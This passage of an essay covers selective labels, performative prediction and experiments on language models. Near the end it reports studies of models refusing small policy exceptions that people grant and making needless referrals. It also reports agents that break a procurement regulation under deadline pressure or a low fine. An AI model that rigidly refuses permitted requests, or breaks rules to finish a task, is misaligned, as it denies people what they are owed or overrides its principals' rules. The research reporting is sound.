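| Fraud filter | New training examples, since no past claim has the label |
| Annual statistics | A note explaining why 2,500 "houses" have disappeared |
| Files sent to energy suppliers | New software wherever a supplier's system accepts only three codes |

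Each change is reasonable, but a different team may be responsible for each, and any of them can cause a delay. In the meantime, a text box for anything the menu leaves out would help applicants and let the agency count boats accurately for the first time.

Some people are missing from the data altogether. In *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, Lerman imagines a New Yorker whose phone, bank cards and toll payments constantly produce data, and a restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who is paid in cash and has no phone or car. Companies often tolerate errors in large datasets because they expect random errors to cancel out. Lerman argues that the absence of poor people isn't random, so collecting more data from everyone else can't correct it. The essay's examples are hypothetical and it includes no measurements, but its point about random error is sound.

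Recording more about people also has drawbacks. Lerman notes that a law requiring companies to collect data in proportion to race or class would intrude on people's privacy twice, first to find out their race or class and then to gather the data. The British ministry kept lists of the transgender people who wrote to it and shared them with government medical officers, who wanted the lists for research.

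An institution could look for missing categories by asking people to describe themselves. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, compare a system's record of a person with that person's own account. They sort the differences into details found only in the account, details found only in the record, and details on which the two disagree. For example, a bank might record that an applicant has been in her job for less than a year, when she explains in her letter that she has just joined the civil service.

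Elstner and Potthast tested the method on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants from the 1970s. These people had left no letters, so six language models wrote 30,000 for them. Two experts annotated 47 of the letters and found, on average, about 24 details per letter that were missing from the applicant's record or more specific than it. This number doesn't measure how much real banks miss, because the models were instructed to invent plausible specifics. The experts also found the task difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.77 when overlapping passages with the same label counted as a match, and 0.34 when the passages had to match exactly. An automatic measure of the difference between letter and record correlated only moderately with the experts' counts, at 0.48. The method may be useful for an occasional audit with real applicants, but it isn't ready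 to check every decision.

### Whether language models entrench ideas

Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model trained on old text could preserve older, less inclusive ways of describing people after society had changed, a risk they called "value-lock". They thought this was likely partly because retraining was expensive. Developers now replace their models often, which weakens that part of the argument.

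Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that frequent retraining could cause a different problem. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take the answers as independent confirmation. The next model then learns from these more confident users, so the same evidence is in effect counted several times.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user receives fresh, noisy evidence at every step. The system gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the system's. The group settles on a wrong answer if:

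$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side measures how much of the system's confidence comes back to it after passing through all the users. Above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates steadily, so early mistakes become permanent. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1. The theorem doesn't give the size of the mistake, and it assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows, and that fact-checking could counteract the loop.

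They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and a tendency shared by all the copies may explain some of the convergence.

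Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could study. Among the most active users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops.

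None of this involved a gatekeeper, but the heating agency makes the same mistake when it treats its records as independent evidence about how people live, even though its own form produced the answers.

### How schemes get revised

Institutions do change their categories. International bodies have revised the disease classification roughly every ten years since the 1890s. A University of Iowa classification of nursing work began with 336 tasks and gained more than 50 between 1992 and the late 1990s, because its designers had nurses try out the categories and suggest new ones. In one UASG test of web forms, 97% of sites accepted new short domain endings, so many developers had updated their checks for the easier cases.

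The American government took longer to let people choose more than one race. Its standard categories dated from 1977, and the Office of Management and Budget allowed multiple answers in October 1997, in time for the 2000 census. Bowker and Star conservatively estimated the cost of the change at several million dollars. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington with their families to demand it. Many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that policy depended on. An old category can be hard to change because people have good reasons to keep it, as well as because software is expensive to replace.

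There were also enough marchers to organise, an advantage the boat dweller may lack. Star says that sharing the label "other" with 20 million people can lead to a social movement, and contrasts this with being the only one, or believing that you are. A form that records every boat as a house makes it harder for boat dwellers to learn how many of them there are.

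## Mathematical models: why a wrongful refusal leaves no trace in the data

It is hard for a lender to count the good borrowers it has turned away. When it lends to someone who defaults, the loss appears in its accounts, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing appears because there was never a loan.

### Outcomes that exist only for people who got through

A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when they exist only for the people a system let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court only finds out whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

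Suppose a lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 810 of them repay. The 100 people it refused might all have defaulted or all have repaid, so the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 81% to 91%. The lender can't narrow that range from its records, and its usual test, which compares predictions with outcomes, covers only the 900 it approved.

An estimate that is too low by chance can then stay too low permanently. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 0.70, and bases the prediction on similar past borrowers. Some applicants have a new kind of income, such as subscriptions to an online newsletter. The lender has ten old records of such people, six of whom repaid, so it estimates their chance of repaying at 0.60, although the true rate is 0.85. It refuses them all and never gets an eleventh record, so the estimate stays at 0.60.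 Retraining the model every month doesn't change this, because it uses the same ten records each time.

A group with a true repayment rate of 0.85 would produce six or fewer repayments in ten loans about 5% of the time. If the lender met twenty new kinds of income, each with that same true rate, it would expect to shut out one of them by chance.

The lender does correct its estimate when it overestimates a group's repayment rate. Suppose another group's true rate is 0.55, but eight of its first ten borrowers happened to repay. The lender approves the next 100, about 55 repay, and the estimate falls to 63/110, or 0.57. The lender then stops approving the group. Over time, it corrects its overestimates but keeps refusing the groups it underestimated. This happens even if nobody is prejudiced and the early records were as likely to overstate a group's repayment rate as to understate it.

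The lender could escape by approving 100 of the newsletter writers at random. It should expect 85 to repay, which would give a new estimate of:

$$\frac{6 + 85}{10 + 100} = \frac{91}{110} \approx 0.83$$

This is above 0.70, so the lender would start approving the whole group.

The trial would also produce about 15 defaults. If the lender earns £300 when a borrower repays and loses £700 when one defaults, it breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.70, which would explain its threshold. At the true rate, the trial would earn £15,000. But the lender doesn't know the true rate, and at its own estimate of 0.60 it would expect 40 defaults and a loss of £10,000, so a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has a good reason not to run the trial. The borrowers who default would also be left with a debt and a damaged credit record.

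A smaller trial would cost less but give the lender less information. Four repayments in a row would raise the estimate to 10/14, or 0.71, and open the gate. But a group whose true rate was 0.60 would repay four in a row about 13% of the time.

### A test of exploration in hiring

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose between exploiting the machine that has paid best so far and exploring the others. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) applied the idea to 88,666 job applications that a large American firm received between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs, and the firm hired about one in ten of those it interviewed.

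Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the applications from before 2018. The algorithms then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 later ones, taking as many people each month as the recruiters had. The standard algorithm ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{E}[Y \mid x] + 1.96\,B(x)$$

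Here $x$ is what the firm recorded about an applicant, and $\hat{E}[Y \mid x]$ is the estimated chance of a hire. The bonus $B(x)$ is larger for applicants who differ more from those whose outcomes are already in the algorithm's data.

Under a rough version of this rule, the lender would approve the newsletter writers. They have only ten records, so the margin of error around their repayment rate of 0.60 is wide, and their score is 0.60 + 1.96 × 0.155, or about 0.90. If their next 100 loans also had a repayment rate of 0.60, the margin would narrow, the score would fall to about 0.69, and the lender would stop approving them.

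| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired | Interviews needed for 100 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% | 313 |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% | 370 |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire. The exploring algorithm also selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, although nobody had programmed it to. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected fell to 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share.

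The study had a selective labels problem of its own, because the firm had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have done from interviewed applicants with similar records. This estimate would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the records left out. The researchers could check for this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been spotting hidden weaknesses, the people they passed should have done better at interview than those passed by lenient recruiters, but they did not.

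The evidence about the downside of exploring is stronger than the evidence about how much an algorithm learns from it. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning during the 16-month test. Each could add an outcome to its data only if the firm had interviewed the person, so an algorithm that selected 50 theatre graduates might have learned from only five. The evidence of faster learning comes from a simulation in which applicants from one group, such as Black applicants, became steadily stronger during the test period. The exploring algorithm detected the change sooner. The study also defines a good applicant as one the firm hired, so this measure reflects any prejudice among the managers who made the offers.

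Exploring takes up the time of the firm's employees, who interview people who turn out to be unsuitable. On these estimates, it produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard algorithm. It also takes interviews away from other applicants, because the number of interviews was fixed. Asian applicants made up 43% of interviewees under the exploring algorithm, against 57% under the recruiters. A failed interview harms an applicant much less than a default harms a borrower, so exploration is easier to justify in hiring than in lending.

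### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Data on approved applicants can also mislead a lender. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments can then cause the default.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 5% of a group would default at the lender's cheapest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.75 points to the default rate. If the lender predicts $p$, the share who default is:

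$$R(p) = 0.05 + 0.75\,p$$

A prediction of 20% leads to a default rate of exactly 20%. The model looks perfectly accurate, but the interest rate caused 15 of every 20 defaults.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a model, and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution uses it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whatever the model. The performative risk is the model's average error, or loss $\ell$, on the data that its own use brings about:

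$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

The lender's prediction of 20% is stable. An analyst who retrained the model on last year's loans would get 20% again and have no reason to change anything. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

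Retraining leads to a stable model if people's response to the model is weak enough. The condition is:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data alters the loss's slope. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.75. A lender that began by predicting 40% would see 35% default, then 31%, then 28%, and after ten rounds would be about one point from the stable prediction of 20%. If each extra point of predicted risk added more than one point of defaults, retraining would instead push the prediction further from the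 stable point.

A model's stability is a poor guide to its quality. At the stable prediction of 20%, the average squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicted no defaults and offered everyone the lowest rate, 5% would default and the error would be only 0.05. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) makes the general point that stable models can be far from the best available, and gives conditions under which an institution can search for the best one efficiently.

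The problem of predictions that change outcomes is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast will still come true if the outcome changes with the forecast without jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find accurate predictions even if the outcome jumps. These predictions can be right on average at every level of predicted risk and within every group on a list the designer chooses.

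But Perdomo also proves that such predictions can be useless. If each borrower's chance of default always equals whatever the lender predicts, a lender that predicts 50% for everyone will see half of them default, even though it can't tell one borrower from another and has the largest possible average error. A lender that predicted 0% for everyone would be right every time, because nobody would default. Both lenders would pass an audit that only checks whether predicted and actual default rates agree.

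### Predictions that defeat themselves

Acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two uses of prediction in hospitals. A model may predict that a patient will soon be readmitted, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. The prediction then looks wrong, even though it helped the patient. Another model may predict that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. That prediction looks right even if treatment would have worked.

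Retraining can do harm in both cases. In the readmission model's new data, patients with certain symptoms would seldom return, and a careless analyst might conclude that they no longer need the extra care. The mortality model's new data would make treating such patients look futile. A gatekeeper's refusal can work like the mortality model. For example, a bank that closes a small firm's account as too risky may cause the missed payments that make the firm look risky to the next bank.

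An institution can't easily find out which effect it is having. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that one generally can't separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it using data from a model with no randomness. Everyone with the same record gets the same prediction, so a lender never sees how those borrowers would have done at a different interest rate. Adding a little randomness to the predictions solves this. Predictions that come in steps also solve it in some circumstances, since two borrowers with nearly identical records may fall into different price bands. In either case, the institution needs to have saved its predictions alongside the outcomes.

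### Learning, steering and the power to do either

An institution can reduce its errors by learning more about people as they are, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second option steering. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is a possible replacement, the replacement's performative risk splits into two parts:

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

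For the lender that predicts 20% and is considering offering everybody the cheapest rate, the learning part is 0.20. That is worse than the current model's 0.16, so the change would fail a test on existing records. The steering part is −0.15 because fewer people would default, which brings the total to 0.05. Steering helps borrowers here, but a firm could equally steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

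How far an institution can steer depends on its power over the people it deals with. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it:

$$P = \sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big]$$

Here $z(u)$ is person $u$'s data now, $z_f(u)$ is what it would be if the firm took action $f$, and dist is the distance between them. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes have none, because people can switch. By this reasoning, a benefits agency has a lot of power, since a refused claimant has nowhere else to apply.

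Researchers can measure this kind of power by experiment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised study that used a browser extension to change where items appeared on search pages and measured the effect on clicks. Consistently moving the top result down distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner then repeat a thought experiment about a shopping site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If the effect is somewhat smaller in second place, Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Apart from the measured 66%, most of these figures are assumptions.

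Search engines rarely refuse a site outright, but ranking it low can have much the same effect and is harder to notice. The demoted site gets few clicks, which a ranking model trained on clicks may treat as evidence that people don't want it.

### Applicants who change their data to pass

People also react to a gatekeeper deliberately. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, applicants know the rule and alter their features to pass. A person with features $x$ chooses new ones, $x'$, to get the best result after subtracting the cost $c$ of the change:

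$$x(\theta) = \arg\max_{x'}\ f_\theta(x') - c(x, x')$$

Suppose a lender approves scores of 70 and above, a loan is worth £500 to each applicant, and anyone can raise their score for £50 a point without becoming a better borrower. Everyone who scores between 60 and 70 will pay to reach 70. The lender sees more defaults and raises the threshold to 80. Now reaching 80 is worth the money only for people who started at 70 or above, so the lender again approves exactly the people it wanted. But a woman who started at 72 has to spend £400 to get a loan she already deserved. If she doesn't know she can buy points, or is unwilling to, the lender refuses her.

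The result is better if applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, because this makes them better borrowers. A rule can encourage this by relying on features that are hard to fake and worth improving. The boat dweller has no such option, because moving ashore would cost far more than the grant.

These models assume that applicants know the rule, calculate perfectly and all respond in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report several problems with these assumptions. For example, if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically, there may be no stable model at all. The rules that work best for the institution also tend to place the heaviest burden on the applicants who deserve to pass. The wider theory of performative prediction avoids assumptions about motives. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains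 that the theory assumes only that people's data respond smoothly to the model. It covers more kinds of behaviour as a result, but it can't explain why a particular person acts as they do.

Applicants can also act together. In a theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, members of a group all add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase, so that the model learns to link it with a good outcome. If the group is a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data and the signal appears in a fraction $\xi$ of ordinary cases, the plan succeeds with probability at least:

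$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

With 1% of the data and a signal found in one ordinary case in 100,000, this figure is 99.9%. In the basic version, though, members can choose the outcomes recorded in their own data. Newsletter writers whom the lender always refuses have no repayments to contribute, so they can't influence the model this way.

### Assumptions that fail for a novel case

Most methods for dealing with selective labels rely on someone similar to the rejected person having been accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The model then selects the riskiest of them to detain, until it has detained as many as a stricter judge would. Analysts can compare how the remaining defendants behaved with how those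 released by the stricter judge behaved. The method works even if judges notice things that the records omit, but it can't assess anyone the lenient judge jailed.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally states the usual requirements for getting a single estimate instead of a range. It assumes that, among people with the same record, approval is unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes strict overlap, meaning that people with any given record have some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. Software with a fixed threshold gives everyone with the same record the same answer, so there is no overlap for the people it always refuses.

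Automation can therefore remove the evidence needed to check it. In the hiring study, every applicant the algorithms chose had some estimated chance of getting an interview from the human recruiters, because the recruiters disagreed with one another. Such inconsistency is unfair to applicants and a good reason to automate, but it also let some unusual people through to show what they could do. An institution that replaces its officials with a fixed rule would have to approve some people at random to get the same information. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve.

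De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They suggest using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This seems sensible where experts agree because they know the answer. But officials may also agree because they all follow the same form, and the method would then treat a boat dweller's refusal as evidence against her.

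Retraining can change how much weight a model gives to each feature, but it can't add a feature that nobody records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their theory of performative prediction doesn't capture Hacking's looping effect, which changes the categories themselves. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before. But people whom a lender has refused for years may have stopped applying, and they won't all come back as soon as it becomes willing to lend to them.

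Even random approvals may fail to reveal wrongful refusals if the lender doesn't record the right category. Suppose the lender's form has no box for newsletter income, so 100 newsletter writers with a repayment rate of 0.85 are grouped under "other" with 900 people whose rate is 0.55. The average rate for the group is 0.58. If the lender approves 100 of the group at random, it should expect about 58 to repay, and it will conclude that it was right to refuse the whole group. About ten of the 100 would be newsletter writers, and eight or nine of those would repay, but the lender would notice this only if it also asked borrowers how they earned their money.

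## Experiments on language models: do they grant exceptions?

A lender whose form has no box for newsletter income could ask applicants to describe their earnings in a letter and have a language model read it. The letter would supply the fact that the form left out, but this helps the applicant only if the fact affects how the model applies the lender's rules. In 2019 Alkhatib and Bernstein saw no software that could revise a rule in response to an unusual case. Researchers have since tested language models for this ability by giving them a rule and a case that the rule seems to fit badly.

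### Ten requests that break a policy

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it. In one, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. In another, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more. The others concern a university place, a business loan, a phone call after hours, a change to a cheap air ticket, a red light, food stamps, a late essay and a pizza delivery. Each scenario had six versions, for a total of 60 conditions. Most versions differed in how far the request broke the policy. The flour, for example, cost from $10.01 to $25.

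In December 2024, an online sample of 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to one version of every scenario and gave a reason. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite; and Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

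People were lenient about small breaches. Of those asked, 92.3% bought the flour at $10.01, and 79.1% gave immediate food stamps to a family whose monthly income was one dollar over the $150 limit. Most (59.6%) accepted a pizza order from 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, while 90.6% refused one from 15 miles outside. The models mostly refused, however small the breach. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 conditions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. In a typical refusal, the model said only that the torn shirt was no longer in its original condition.

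Several of the scenarios test cases that the rule's writer foresaw, which are slightly different from novel ones. Whoever sets an income limit of $150 knows that some families will earn $151, and has decided that they should wait (up to 45 days, in this scenario). The shirt policy's writer probably had careless customers in mind and forgot about shirts that arrive damaged, so that scenario is closer to a novel case. So is the red-light scenario, in which a driver sees someone collapse on the pavement ahead. The models were most flexible in these two scenarios, which is mildly encouraging for people with novel cases, such as the boat dweller.

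The human answers are also a rough standard. Only about 50 people saw each version, and some of the results are hard to defend. People refused the return most often when the shirt had arrived ripped in half, and they were more likely to reject a sick applicant who scored 690 on the admissions test than one who scored 490. People also disagreed with each other. If 79.1% of them approve the family at $151, two picked at random will disagree about 33% of the time (2 × 0.791 × 0.209).

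### What makes a model more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues tried several ways of bringing the models closer to people. They measured the result as the average gap between the two refusal rates, $r$, over the $n$ conditions tested:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\,r_k^{\text{model}} - r_k^{\text{people}}\right|$$

Asking models to reason within an ethical theory made little difference, because their answers used each theory to justify keeping the rule. GPT-4o's answers cited the risk of upsetting the friend when it was prompted to judge the extra cent by its consequences, and described the purchase as a minor breach of integrity when it was prompted to consider virtue. Under the virtue prompt, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout still differed significantly from people in every condition, GPT-4o in all but two and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all but eight. Having GPT-4o-mini write out its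 moral reasoning step by step reduced the gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Each fine-tuned model learned from people's answers to a single scenario.

| Average gap from people, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
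| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, but they cover only four or five scenarios because OpenAI's system rejected the other training sets. Gemini, however, did slightly better without the explanations.

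The models also became more flexible in scenarios they had not trained on. A further test suggested that their decisions matched people's sense of how serious each breach was, and that they had not just become more likely to approve everything. This would help an agency that can't foresee novel cases, because it could train a model on explained decisions about familiar ones. But the agency would have less control over where the model became lenient. A model that learned to accept late forms might also start accepting incomes above the limit.

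Matching people's refusal rates can also make a model's decisions arbitrary. The fine-tuned models in the main tests answered with some randomness, so a model that matched people perfectly would approve about four in five families at $151 and refuse the rest for no reason. With the randomness turned down, the models usually gave the same answer every time to a given version, and they were still more lenient than before fine-tuning.

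A more detailed prompt might achieve some of this without any training. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) had GPT-4o identify the user's goal, decide whether the rule was firm or flexible, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. In 19 of 20 scenarios, the model's decision matched the answer Khan had chosen in advance. It matched in 16 when Khan simply asked the question, and in 15 when Khan added an instruction to think step by step. The improvement over simply asking is three scenarios, and Khan both designed the prompt and chose the answers, so it needs a larger test.

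### Models in the place of judges

In *Judge AI*, the legal scholars Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

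Their second study, on GPT-5, used a problem in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the AI applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Strictness is easier to defend here than in the war crimes case, because nobody has a legitimate interest in a judge making such errors.

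Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied direct conflicts between a legal rule and a fair result. Their six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide.

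So the models could take fairness into account, but they failed to give it partial weight. A council that told its model to follow the form would probably refuse the boat dweller. If it told the model to be fair, it might pay her, but it might also pay people whose incomes were well over the limit.

A model's strictness also depends on which principle it treats as the rule. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when the other party would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. An institution that switched from one of these models to the other could reverse nearly all its decisions of this kind without changing its policy.

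### When a strict answer is the right one

Many people who write rules want others to follow them exactly. The friend with the birthday cake would presumably forgive one cent, but a legislature that sets an income limit usually expects officials to apply it. If a counsellor approves the family at $151, the family at $152 has nearly as good a claim. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have legal consequences or affect many people. They also point out that professionals may follow policy more closely than the laypeople in their study, who had no budget to protect or manager to answer to.

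Human leniency may be bias, since being sympathetic doesn't improve a war crimes defendant's legal argument. Posner and Saran reply, in a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, that judges' ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome is a strength. As evidence that GPT-4o did worse than the judges, they note that it decided much as students did, and that few people think students make better judges. This argument holds only if professionals are right where they differ from students. The experiment can't show whether judges have learned when to bend a rule or have just become used to bending it.

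Written scenarios also remove a good reason for caution, which is that the customer's claim might be false. In the shirt scenario, the model is told as a fact that the shirt arrived torn. A real company would have only the customer's word, and if it believed everyone, it would pay for shirts that customers had torn themselves. An employee could ask for a photograph or consult a manager, but the experiment allowed only a yes or no answer.

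*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) did let models pass a request to someone with more authority. The study tested eight models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two Qwen 2.5 models, two small Llama 3 models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4) on 2,400 cases drawn from reports on aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. When a model decided alone, it passed on an average of 3.79% of the requests that it should have granted or refused itself. These needless referrals rose to 28.27% when three copies of the model examined each request first, one for breaches of policy, one for hidden harm and one for the need for oversight. Overall accuracy fell from about 59% to 55%. The rise in referrals is unsurprising because each copy was checking for a reason not to go ahead. A council that divided its checks in this way would probably hold more unusual claims, which would do little harm if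 an officer read them promptly.

None of these defences covers a wrongful refusal. The boat dweller qualifies for payment under the council's policy, so refusing her carries out nobody's wishes. To handle both claims correctly, a model would have to distinguish the family at $151, who fall outside a limit somebody chose, from the boat dweller, whose case is missing from the menu. The exception tests measured how often models grant exceptions, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether models can make this distinction.

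### Agents that break rules to finish a task

Models can be much less strict when a rule interferes with their own work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. For one order, the cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 4.7 Flash.

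When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine, ten of the models always recommended a certified supplier. When the prompt added that the company probably wouldn't be audited and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the extra cost of complying, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the prompt described a larger fine as likely, so it had apparently treated the smaller fine as the price of not complying.

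Across all the basic conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures understate how well the models followed the rule, because in a third of the conditions the prompt said that using a certified supplier wasn't mandatory. Deadlines had a more worrying effect. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once an employee said the order was urgent. Few violations were concealed, since 96% of the recommendations that broke the rule mentioned it.

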